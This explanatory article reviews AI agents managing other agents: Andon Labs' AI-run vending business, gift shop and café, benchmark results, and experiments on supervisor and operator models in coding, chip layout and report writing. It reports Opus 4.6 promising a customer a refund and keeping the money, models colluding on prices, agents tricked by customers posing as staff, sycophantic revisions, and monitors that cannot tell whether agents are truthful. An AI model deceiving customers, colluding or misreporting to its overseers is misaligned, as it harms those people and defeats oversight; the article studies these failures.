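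If this was Project Vend, Cash had already been at work for months by August 2025, when Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. The shop's steady profits began only in October, so a later change may explain them better than Cash's arrival does.

People stopped the worst mistakes in these deployments. One agent drafted an email to MIT offering to license algorithms for a customer, and a human reviewer blocked it. Another agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 to customers who had posed as Andon Labs staff, but a person had to complete any purchase, and no order went out. A third sold almost everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1 during a "happy hour". It promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 of revenue. It cancelled orders after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable and it asked Andon Labs for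 guidance.

Andon Labs found that a reminder about profit from an employee or a friendly customer often put an agent back on track. Part of Cash's job was to supply such reminders automatically. The question about the happy hour may have worked because the person asking it had looked at the prices from outside the agents' conversation, whereas another enthusiastic agent would have joined in.

Andon Labs also ran separate monitoring agents, which had no authority over the shops. These monitors read short, overlapping stretches of messages and alerted staff to obvious misbehaviour. With so little context, they often couldn't tell whether an agent was telling the truth. A second system later sent longer stretches of the record to a reasoning model, which could find patterns that developed more slowly, but only after the fact.

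### A store and a café under AI managers

According to Lichtenberg, by mid-2026 each of Andon Labs' businesses had a lead agent, which he calls a "mechanical CEO", running it with other agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Luna, which runs on Claude models, is the lead agent at Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed the lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit.

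Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes it as effectively the chief executive. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. Luna told Sherwood News much the same, but an agent's own account isn't good evidence of its independence.

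People do the physical work and much of the supervising. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, so nobody's livelihood depends on Luna alone. Its staff review serious decisions and can step in over Slack. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that software continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks them. Felix, a clerk quoted by Slashdot, said it felt "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist.

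The best-documented failure concerns a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to LobsterBlog's summary of a TIME report, however, Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a manager at the lab had made clear that they wanted the worker dismissed.

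In both versions, Luna recommended dismissal only after people at the lab had stepped in. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. Sources disagree on how lenient Luna had been until then. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) counts 27 late arrivals without a warning.

The monitoring software may have had little chance of detecting this. It compares Luna's conduct with Andon Labs' instructions, but the attendance policy was Luna's own. Unless someone copied the policy into those instructions, the software had no rule to check the lateness against.

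Cash had found reasons to excuse customers in 2025, and a year later Luna was excusing staff, despite running on a far more capable model, Claude Fable 5. In July an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, sent no further word, and opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". Some patience with employees is good, and workers praised Luna for it. But etailment also reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees checked for themselves.

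Staff also corrected Luna's smaller errors when they knew more about the shop than it did. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Felix to pick it up. Felix also sometimes ignored orders to check something in the back, because obeying would have left the shop unattended.

An agent called Mona, at the café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, so they had caught these mistakes only after the café had paid for them.

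Mona's later decision to stop ordering fresh food did more damage. It stopped over the summer after seeing that the café was throwing pastries away, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). By November the café's only food was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, and lunchtime customers were walking out. Mona had reduced waste by giving up food sales. A barista could see this every day but couldn't make up for the lack of food by working well.

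In these businesses, the workers and Andon Labs' staff corrected the AI manager far more often than it corrected anyone else. AI operators might not have corrected the manager. The operations agents in the vending business never tried to overrule their chief executive, and an agent in the baristas' place might have looked for a way to cook the eggs.

Nearly all the reported incidents involve Luna or Mona dealing with people or suppliers. Neither Andon Labs nor the press describes a case in which a lead agent rejected a procurement agent's order or sent its work back, so the store and café provide little evidence of how well a lead agent supervises other agents.

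### Company claims and the shops' results

Petersson told *Fortune* in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the vending agents, and Lichtenberg reports his claim that the businesses run without human decision-makers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the dismissal two months later, when people at the lab prompted the recommendation, reviewed it and carried it out. Petersson also reported that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection, which is to its credit, though an inspection of working conditions doesn't measure how well an agent runs a business.

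In September, Andon Labs offered outsiders the system behind its shops under the name Pion. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, which includes a French translation of the launch post, reports the company's view that leading models could run a vending machine profitably by late 2025. It attributes the store's and café's early losses to rent and wages, and reports that newer models have improved quality, though Andon Labs gives no figure for this. A Russian report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), describes the projects on Pion as still losing money.

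Andon Market's financial results are poor. After five months it had taken in about $20,000 and owed Anthropic about the same amount for use of the model, according to etailment. LobsterBlog reports a remaining balance of $61,186, which implies total spending of about $59,000 and a loss of about $39,000. But News Anyway puts the rent at $7,500 a month, so five months of rent plus Anthropic's charges would come to $57,500. That would leave about $1,500 for all the stock and the wages of two full-time workers, so the published balance probably leaves out some costs and the real loss is likely to be larger.

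The café was doing no better in the autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the cost of running Mona matched or exceeded its revenue.

As with Project Vend, no comparison shows how much the lead agent contributes. Andon Labs does not appear to have published results for the same business run by a flat team of agents or by a single agent. A trial in one or two shops would not settle the matter either, because large differences between businesses run by the same system could easily hide a manager's effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one AI system more than doubled monthly revenue at one of its businesses, while revenue at another stayed 3% below its level at purchase.

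Pion also has the weakness seen in the newsroom trial. An agent called Andonos gives tasks to the other agents, tracks their progress and updates the human owner, who can step in at any level but does not have to deal with the other agents directly. An owner who relies on Andonos for news is in the same position as Cash was with Claudius, and will learn of a false report only by checking it against another source, such as the bank account.

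### How much a better operator achieves alone

Andon Labs has clearer measurements of single agents. Its Vending-Bench test has one agent run a simulated vending business for a simulated year. When the company built the test in late 2024, every model struggled, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to report a supposed cybercrime to the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 passed Andon Labs' human baseline without another agent supervising it.

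Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Changing the model more than doubled the result, so it could also account for much of the improvement in Project Vend, though a simulation can't show how much.

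Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's result. This is consistent with Opus 4 beating a human a year earlier, because that was a different test and the $63,000 is an estimate of good play that no person has necessarily achieved.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a higher figure, an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 was competing against machines run by two other models, and the three could email one another and coordinate prices, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the single-agent results.

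Newer models don't always earn more, either. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but behaved better. Some of the earlier gains came from dishonest tactics. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar counted. Anthropic changed its training before Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs saw much less deception afterwards.

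This changes what a supervisor would need to catch. An agent with Cash's instructions to pursue profit would encourage the wrong behavior in an operator like Opus 4.6, and might well approve of withholding the refund because it improved the margin.

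## A manager model directing a coding model

Liu tested a cheap model on the same software repair problems with and without a supervisor, a comparison nobody made for the AI shops and their chief executive. The model solved 51% of the problems alone, 53% when a supervisor only reviewed its work, and 62% when the supervisor also planned it. Liu concludes that a supervisor's value comes from directing the work, and later experiments support this more firmly than the original results do.

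### Five arrangements

The problems come from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Liu used 200 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version made for cheaper testing. A patch (a set of code edits) solves a problem if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that already passed still pass.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strong model and GPT-5-mini the weak one. In the full pipeline, the supervisor sends operators to explore the project, plans the repair from their reports and reviews the result. Liu limited each round to three exploration tasks after the supervisor wrote 317 for one fault in an early run and crashed the system.

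In the review-only version, the operator works without a plan, and the supervisor judges the patch from the edits and a summary of the operator's commands.

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Strong-model tokens per problem | Weak-model tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supervisor, weak operator, full pipeline | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | 0 |
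| Strong reviewer, weak operator | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 0 | 15,000 |
| Weak supervisor, weak operator, full pipeline | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 | 75,000 |

The last arrangement ran on only 50 problems. Of those, the weak model alone solved 22 (44%) and the full pipeline with a strong supervisor solved 32 (64%).

Providers charge for models by the token, a short piece of text. The full pipeline used about a fifth as many strong-model tokens as the strong model working alone, for a similar score, but more than twice as many tokens in total. If each model has a single price per token, the pipeline saves money only when the weak model's price is less than 39% of the strong model's. GPT-5-mini was free on the service Liu used, so it met this condition. Liu estimated the token counts from typical prompts and sessions and did not check them against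 bills.

### What review added

Review alone raised the number of solved problems from 101 to 106. In the earlier formula, the operator's error rate without review is about 49%. To produce this gain, the supervisor must have rescued about 6% of the bad patches if it spoiled no good ones, or about 11% if it spoiled 5% of the good ones. Liu doesn't report how many good and bad patches the supervisor sent back, so we can't tell whether it missed most errors or caught many and added new ones.

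The reviewer also had little information. It couldn't run the project's tests, and for the first 50 or so problems it wasn't given the code around the edits. Liu added that code for the next batch and later relaxed the limits on what the operator could do. The review-only score therefore averages several versions of the system, and the final version might have done better on the early problems.

This version solved 53% of the problems in the first batch, 59% in the second, 63% in the third and 36% in the fourth. The last two batches used the same software, and Liu attributes the fall to the limits of review on hard problems, where the full pipeline was more stable. The evidence for this is thin, because the last batch was the hardest for every arrangement and the weak model's own score on it is missing. Over larger groups, the two versions declined by similar amounts. The review-only version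 fell from 56% on the first hundred problems to 51% on the second, and the full pipeline fell from 64% to 60%.

### How much could be chance

With 200 problems, a score of this kind is uncertain by about seven points either way. Treating the arrangements as separate samples gives these approximate 95% ranges for the differences:

- The full pipeline's gain over the weak model alone is between 2 and 21 points.
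- The gain from review alone is between −7 and 13 points.
- The full pipeline's lead over review alone is between −1 and 18 points.

The full pipeline probably helped, but the effect of review could be anywhere from moderately harmful to substantially helpful. Directing is likely better than reviewing, though this is not established. All the arrangements were tested on the same 200 problems, so comparing them problem by problem would be more precise, but Liu gives only totals.

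The full pipeline's gain may also be inflated. Liu tried three ways of instructing the operator on 50 problems and kept the one that solved the most, 32. These appear to be the 50 problems used for the weak supervisor, and to be among the 200. A design chosen for its results on certain problems will usually do better on those problems than on others. On the 50, the full pipeline solved 10 more problems than the weak model alone, a gain of 20 points. On the other 150, it solved 13 more (92 to 79), a gain of about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

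The pipeline with the weak supervisor solved only one problem fewer than the weak model alone, which is little support for Liu's description of that supervisor as worse than none. Two runs of an identical system differed by the same amount in a test on ten problems, solving five the first time and four the second. The comparison between supervisors is more convincing, because the same pipeline solved 11 more of the 50 problems with the strong supervisor than with the weak one. Even that gap probably overstates the strong supervisor's advantage, because Liu had tuned the instructions with that supervisor in place.

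The safer conclusion is that the weak supervisor increased token costs fivefold without a visible benefit. This is a reason to doubt that adding a supervisor is enough to improve a model's performance.

### What the full pipeline changed

Besides adding the supervisor's plan, the full pipeline ran the operator in 4 to 12 sessions per problem, compared with two or three in the review-only version and one when the operator worked alone. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra work. The weak supervisor's result is evidence against this, because that arrangement used the most tokens and solved no more problems than the weak model alone. But Liu didn't give the weak model the same number of tokens to explore and retry by itself, which would have been a fairer test.

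Liu also didn't test a supervisor that planned the repair without reviewing it. The 9-point lead over review alone is therefore the combined effect of exploration, planning and a different way of handling retries.

The handling of retries may have mattered a lot. The pipeline solved 26 of 50 problems when the operator had to follow the plan exactly on every attempt, and 27 when it could always use its judgement. It solved 32 when the operator could use its judgement on the first attempt but had to follow corrections exactly after that. The operator failed to submit a valid patch for 8 problems under the strict rule, 5 under the loose rule, and none under the combined one. Much of the gain could have come from submitting a patch each time. Software can detect a missing patch and start another attempt without a model's judgement.

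Liu also compared the full pipeline with the strong model alone on 50 problems. Both solved 28, only the strong model solved one more, and only the pipeline solved another four (an appendix lists five). The problems only the pipeline solved tended to involve several files, where a plan kept the operator from getting lost. The one only the strong model solved involved long debugging, in which each failed attempt suggested what to try next. A supervisor that sees only summaries can't easily plan for such discoveries.

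### Wrong plans and imaginary repairs

Early versions of the system let the supervisor read the project's files. The supervisor often read a file and wrongly declared that the fix was already in place. These versions each solved at most one of five test problems. A version without file access solved two, and one that could also ask for further exploration solved three. Five problems are far too few to measure the effect, but the false declarations are a clear fault, because an operator would have had no reason to repair code that its supervisor considered sound.

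Liu suggests that the supervisor compared the file with code it had memorized in training. The projects are public and their maintainers fixed these faults years ago, so a model's training data may well include the repaired code. That would also affect the test of directing, because a strong supervisor that has partly memorized the real fix can put it in the plan. It would be less useful on private code that was not in its training data. Liu did not test for this.

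Memorisation is a known worry with these problems. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) asks whether models have learned to solve SWE-bench or memorised it. It cites an explanation from OpenAI of why OpenAI no longer uses SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 problems, to measure leading models. Liu's experiment, reported in a single-author preprint, used one such benchmark, one programming language, one strong model and one weak model.

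Weak supervisors failed differently. GPT-5-mini wrote plans that looked reasonable but named files that didn't exist, missed the cause of the fault or confidently misread the operators' reports. The operators carried out these plans. After a failed attempt, the supervisor often proposed another wrong approach, so further rounds brought the work no closer to a solution. Liu doesn't count how often each problem occurred.

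Operators also caused problems. Given a broad instruction, GPT-5-mini sometimes described what it intended to read and then stopped. Given too much freedom, it tried to improve code unrelated to the fault. But that freedom could also make up for a gap in the plan. In one problem from the astronomy library Astropy, an early version of the system succeeded only because the operator added a parameter that the supervisor hadn't asked for. Another run of the same system omitted the parameter and failed.

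Liu attributes all these failures to training. Developers train agents to read, think and act in a single session, so a model restricted to planning or executing has had little practice at that role. One supervisor without file access asked an imaginary user to approve access. Lack of practice plausibly explains that request, but Liu trained no models and so could not test the explanation. A model that is bad at diagnosing faults would write bad plans even with plenty of practice at delegating.

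### Changing only the plan

No one seems to have independently repeated Liu's experiment. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports the closest later test, which changed only the source of the plan given to the operator, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The operator worked inside Claude Code on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and no supervisor reviewed the result.

The operator solved 42.8% of the problems without a plan, 48.2% with a plan it wrote itself, 49.2% with a plan from a much larger open model, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planning model could explore the project at length before the operator started, so part of the 15-point gain over no plan may come from the extra exploration. The operator's own plan is a better comparison because the operator could explore just as much when writing it. The operator solved 9.6 percentage points more with Sonnet's plan than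 with its own, far more than chance would normally produce on 500 problems.

This is better evidence for directing than Liu's, because the test was larger and nothing else about the supervision changed. It also casts doubt on two of Liu's conclusions. The planners could read the files and their plans still helped, so a strong model with file access can direct well in at least some systems. The operator, Qwen, also scored 5.4 points higher with its own plan than with none, though that gain could be partly luck. Liu's weak model gained nothing from a weak supervisor, perhaps because GPT-5-mini's plans relied on summaries, while Qwen looked at the code before writing its plan.

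Claude Opus 4.5 is more capable than Sonnet 4.5, but its plans were slightly less useful, with scores of 54.2% and 56.0% in two runs. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans spelled out more of the steps that a small operator needs. The gap is only 9 to 18 problems out of 500, so it may be due to chance.

They then trained the operator on 576 successful repairs by a stronger model, each with a plan followed by the work. The trained operator solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with a plan it wrote itself, close to the untrained operator's score under Sonnet. This result partly supports Liu's view that training is the bottleneck, but training on a stronger model's work might have improved the operator in other ways. The result also suggests that training could make a planning supervisor less necessary. The benefit was smaller in other agent software. In OpenCode, for example,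 the score rose from 46.0% without a plan to 49.4% with training and a self-written plan.

A good plan helps only if the operator uses it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested agents on software, web and simulated physical tasks. General-purpose operators followed the structure of their declared plans in only a minority of runs, and less often when the plans were longer. Some departures will be sensible, as with the Astropy parameter, but a supervisor that reviews only the final patch may not detect that the operator abandoned its plan.

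Anthropic's current instructions for developers, *Advisor tool*, tell an operator to look around first and then consult the stronger model before it starts editing, because advice is most useful before the operator has settled on an approach. In Anthropic's tests, an early reminder to ask for advice raised the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 7 points. But on tasks where the operator would normally have waited until at least its seventh turn to ask, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the advisor had too little information. Liu's exploration rounds likewise delay the plan until the supervisor has some findings to work from.

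The service also rejects any advisor less capable than the operator, and Anthropic warns that the benefit shrinks as the two get closer in ability. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but the warning fits Liu's results.

### Swapping the roles of newer models

*Who Plans, Who Edits?* (Dai and Mohammadi, 2026) is the most direct test of which job needs the better model. Its agents repaired the physical layouts of analog chips, a task that differs from coding but has a similar loop. A planner diagnosed the fault and listed the changes to make, and an editor turned each change into commands. Engineering software checked the layout after every edit, so no model could approve a bad repair.

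The cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded in 1 of 11 runs alone and in 16 of 17 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive model in the test, as its planner. When Luna planned and Astra edited, the pair succeeded in 3 of 11. A Claude pair showed a smaller difference in the same direction, succeeding in 10 of 17 runs when Opus 5.5 planned for Haiku 4.5 and in 6 of 11 when Haiku planned. Both orders use the same two models, so the results support having the stronger one plan, at least on this task, though other researchers have reported gains from weak models coordinating strong agents. Three of Luna's failures as a planner, covering every run on one chip, involved plans in a format that the software couldn't read.

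But each of the four stronger models repaired the layout in every run when it worked alone, and on all three chips the cheapest reliable choice was a mid-priced model by itself. On a converter chip, dividing the work between Astra and Luna cost $0.58 per successful repair, compared with $1.19 for Astra alone and $0.28 for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, alone. Pairs with Haiku as the editor generally cost more than their planners alone, because Haiku wasn't cheap enough per token, wrote long replies and often failed.

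Liu compared the pipeline only with a weak model and an expensive one, so it is unclear whether a mid-priced model would have cost less. Dai and Mohammadi also tested four new faults. Sol alone repaired the layout in 6 of 8 attempts at $0.10 per success, failing both times on the hardest fault. Astra alone succeeded in 7 of 8 at $0.42 per success. When Astra planned and the system brought in stronger editors after each failure, 6 of 8 attempts succeeded at $1.02 per success.

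Dividing the work could also make models fail at a task they could do alone. One task involved an amplifier chip with two connected faults, where repairing one could make the other worse. Sol, Opus and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in all nine runs alone, but in only one of ten when they planned for a cheap editor. Using the same model as both planner and editor did not solve the problem, and only one of seven later attempts succeeded. Dai and Mohammadi think that a model working alone could see all the evidence and make one repair that dealt with both faults. The planners had split the repair into separate instructions, and each editing call received only one.

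## Report-writing teams with and without a manager who can demand revisions

Tests can show whether a software repair works, but companies also want teams of agents to write reports, which have no single correct answer to check against. In September 2026, Burak Agachan, Max van Duijn and Amirhossein Zohrehvand of Leiden University tested a managing agent on report writing in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. The same agents wrote each report twice, once under a manager that could force revisions and once under a manager that could only comment. The reports written without forced revisions scored slightly higher and cost less. The drafts suggest that revising caused the difference, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the manager's authority from the effect of revising itself.

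### One team under two sets of rules

Each report assessed a gaming laptop for a business reader, using the laptop's Amazon listing and customer reviews. The 43 laptops all had the same graphics chip and at least five reviews each. Each report needed six sections, including technical specifications, the root causes of customers' complaints, and recommendations.

Five agents worked on the report. A researcher collected the product specifications and reviews, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer drafted the report, and a critic checked the draft. The critic had a tool that compared claims in the draft with the stored product data and reviews, and labelled each claim verified, partial or unverified according to how similar the texts were. The fifth agent, the manager, decided which agent worked next. All the agents read and added to a shared record.

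In the flat team, the manager passed the work along in a fixed order and could add comments, but its instructions gave it no authority to reject anything. In the hierarchical team, the manager read the record after every step and could order an agent to redo its work, up to twice per report. An agent that ignored the order would have faced no penalty.

The 86 runs form 43 pairs. For each laptop, Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned models to the five roles from a pool of five (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3), and kept the same assignment for both versions of the report. Unhelpful reviews or a weak writer therefore lowered the quality of both versions. Comparing the two scores for the same laptop removes most of that variation, so a small effect is easier to detect.

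The two teams differed in more than the manager's authority to demand revisions, although the researchers describe that as the only difference. The manager of the flat team saw only the latest piece of work, not the whole record. More importantly, the flat team stopped as soon as the critic had finished, so its writer could not use the critic's comments to revise the report. The experiment therefore compares first drafts with reports that the writer had usually revised. A third team, whose writer could revise after reading the critic's comments but without an order from the manager, would have shown whether authority matters in itself. The experiment also didn't include a single agent writing reports alone, so the results can't show whether either team did better than one agent would have.

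### Slightly better reports at lower cost

The same five models served as judges. Each scored every report from 1 to 5 on six qualities and had to write an analysis before each score. The clarity score averages structure, coherence and conciseness. The utility score averages how practical the recommendations were, how well the report traced complaints to their causes, and its "strategic depth", meaning how explicitly it connected the product's faults to business consequences.

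| Measure (average per report) | Flat team | Manager can force revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, out of 5 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

The flat team's reports scored higher on utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030). Here d is the average gap in score between the two versions of a report, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps across laptops. Both gaps were tiny, averaging 0.094 points on a five-point scale. The flat version had the higher overall score for 28 laptops, the hierarchical version for 14, and they tied on one.

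Most of the difference came from two of the six qualities. Reports from the flat teams averaged 4.70 for strategic depth and 4.18 for conciseness, compared with 4.56 and 3.98 for reports from the teams with a manager. Only the difference in strategic depth remained significant in both of the researchers' statistical tests after they corrected for making six comparisons. Scores for some of the other qualities left little room for improvement. For example, 98% of the reports scored at least 4.9 for the practicality of their recommendations.

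The hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer. The final reports were about the same length, so the extra tokens went into the agents' intermediate work, including the manager's reading of the record.

The forced revisions didn't improve factual accuracy either, because the reports had almost no errors to fix. A corrected version of the researchers' checking program found that 85 of the 86 reports had every listed specification right. The one error was in a hierarchical report, which named a processor that wasn't in the listing. The first version of the program had flagged many errors in both sets of reports, but many of these were false alarms. For instance, it sometimes mistook a graphics card's memory for the laptop's main memory.

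### What changed between drafts

The hierarchical reports used 53% more hedging words, such as "may", "possible" and "suggests", but this was only about two extra words in a report of roughly a thousand. Across all 43 reports, "may" appeared 29 times in the hierarchical versions and 13 times in the flat ones.

Agachan and colleagues recovered every draft from the logs, so they could see when the extra hedging appeared. The hierarchical writers' first drafts had 3.57 hedging words per 1,000, compared with the flat team's 3.30, a difference that chance could explain. The drafts were also similar in length and range of vocabulary. In the 31 of 43 runs where the writer produced a second draft, hedging rose from 3.50 to 5.45 words per 1,000, and the reports grew by an average of 38 words. About 88% of the words in a typical second draft came from the first draft in the same order. None of the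 34 revisions was a thorough rewrite, and one changed nothing.

Comparing the drafts gives the experiment's best evidence that revision changed the text, since the laptop, the writer and the underlying model all stayed the same. The evidence that revision lowered quality is weaker. Each additional revision loop was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity, but the managers chose which drafts to send back and may well have chosen the weaker ones. Assigning revisions at random would have avoided this problem.

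The 0.14 figure also depends heavily on three runs in which the manager requested a third revision and the software rejected the request. Without those runs, it falls to 0.07. In one of them, the software had appended 576 words of the analyst's notes to the report, which presumably lowered the report's conciseness score.

In the 11 runs where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones. The difference could easily be chance, and the manager had been satisfied from the start in these runs. Still, the result fits the idea that giving a manager the power to demand revisions does no harm when the manager doesn't use it.

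The judges scored only finished reports, which is a more basic gap. The first drafts resembled the flat team's reports in their wording, but no one has checked whether they were as good, or whether the second drafts were worse. The same judges could settle this by scoring all 43 first drafts, which would cost around $11 at the researchers' estimate of about 25 cents per report.

It is also unclear what the writers added. Roughly 120 words of a typical second draft were new, and only about two of the additional words were hedges. The researchers describe the additions as qualifying material and padding, but they measured overlap, length, vocabulary and hedging, not what the new sentences said.

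### Compliance without reconsideration

Agachan and colleagues think the writers were being sycophantic. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and those ratings tend to favour agreement with the user. A model trained this way can learn to give in when a user objects instead of defending its answer. A manager's order to revise closely resembles a user's objection, so it may trigger the same habit.

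A writer told to improve its report also usually had the same reviews and specifications as before, because the managers sent work back to the writer, the analyst or the critic, but apparently never to the researcher. The writer couldn't easily produce a better analysis from the same material, but it could show that it had responded. For example, changing "the hinge is badly designed" to "the hinge may be badly designed" is a small edit that leaves the argument unchanged but gives the next reader less to object to.

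An experiment with simulated auditors supports the first half of this explanation. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), agents estimated items in a fictional manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers' unpaid bills, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. After the agent gave its estimate, someone told it that the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Under auditing standards, an estimate should change only for a new reason, but the agents revised theirs when the objection came from the partner in charge. Some models moved only towards the more conservative figure, which resembles the Leiden writers' hedging.

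But the agents also changed their estimates for a colleague of equal rank and for a reviewer from another firm. The client's finance chief was the only one for whom most of them did not. If the Leiden writers behave the same way, removing the manager's authority would not prevent the problem as long as another agent could still ask them to revise. The flat team may have avoided it simply because its writer never had another turn. Wang studied numerical estimates and did not try to explain the agents' behaviour, so the parallel is only suggestive.

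The writer may have hedged because its claims lacked support. In all 31 runs with a second draft, it made its first revision after the critic had reviewed the report and had the chance to check claims with its tool. If the critic had found a claim unsupported, adding "may" was the right correction. The researchers' original collection held only about ten reviews per laptop, which is little evidence for confident statements about design faults. The researchers acknowledge that their list of hedging words can't distinguish justified doubt from evasion. They also didn't measure whether the reports' analytical claims were true, so the revised reports could have been more honest and still have scored lower.

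Model judges might even have penalised the reports for hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama 3 8B, a small model, accepted 95% of one set of correct answers before the change but only 48% after it. The larger Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%, and human judges judged the answers by their correctness. The Leiden judges are much newer and probably less easily swayed. Agachan and colleagues do not report testing whether the reports with the most hedging lost marks, and two extra words per report may be too few for a judge to notice.

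Other studies also find that models revise badly, even with proper feedback. *Seq@K* (2026) examined 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all of the feedback, while 22% addressed none of it. Many revisions in the first group still failed because the model had broken something that was right before. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised their own answers to reasoning questions up to five times, but the revisions stopped adding information almost immediately. Starting from another model's answer helped only if that model was stronger, and only in the first round. The Leiden managers came from the same pool of models as the writers, so many of them were no stronger than the writers.

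Revision can improve writing when the reviser knows what to aim for. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a system that generates explicit criteria for a piece of writing and uses them to assess each draft. Six writing models scored higher with this feedback than without it, although the system's own developers ran the test. The Leiden manager had much less guidance. Its only criterion for judging the writer's draft was whether the report had the six required sections, and nearly all the reports already scored well for structure. Its guide did not mention conciseness or strategic depth, the two qualities on which the hierarchical team fell furthest behind.

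### How much the scores can bear

The judges agreed poorly on how good a report was, partly because GPT-5.4 marked much more harshly than the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.17 for clarity and between 0.22 and 0.30 for utility. The harsh marking is less of a problem when comparing two versions of a report, because a judge that is equally harsh on both doesn't affect the gap between their scores.

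The utility result was more robust than the clarity result. On utility, all five judges favoured the flat team on average, and the result stayed significant when the researchers left out any one of them. On clarity, GPT-5.4 slightly favoured the hierarchical reports, and leaving out any one of three other judges raised the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The five judges could agree and still be wrong, because their developers trained them in similar ways and they may share preferences that people don't. The researchers therefore asked two people to compare the two versions of the report for 20 laptops without knowing which was which. The raters chose the flat report in 21 of the 39 comparisons that didn't end in a tie, one in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19. With so few comparisons, the true preference for flat reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, so this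 check neither supports nor contradicts the judges.

The experiment also covers only one type of report, one type of product, one generation of models and one set of instructions for the manager. It is good evidence that this manager cost more and brought no measurable benefit, but weaker evidence that it did harm. It is unknown whether a better-instructed manager would do the same on a legal memo or a long research report.

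### Would authority pay if the manager could check?

Agachan and colleagues conclude from their results that a manager with the power to demand revisions is worth using when it can verify something, but is a liability when it can only give an opinion. They present this almost as a finding in their abstract, but they didn't test it. They would have needed a condition in which the writers made checkable mistakes that the manager could detect. The specifications were the only part of the report with clear right answers, and the writers got almost all of them right.

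The other half of the rule is also less certain than it looks, because these managers had more than opinions to go on. The critic could check claims with its tool, and the manager received the labels. One could fairly object that this wasn't real verification, since a claim can resemble something in a review and still be false. But in that case the experiment shows what happens with a weak check, and provides little evidence about having no check or a good one.

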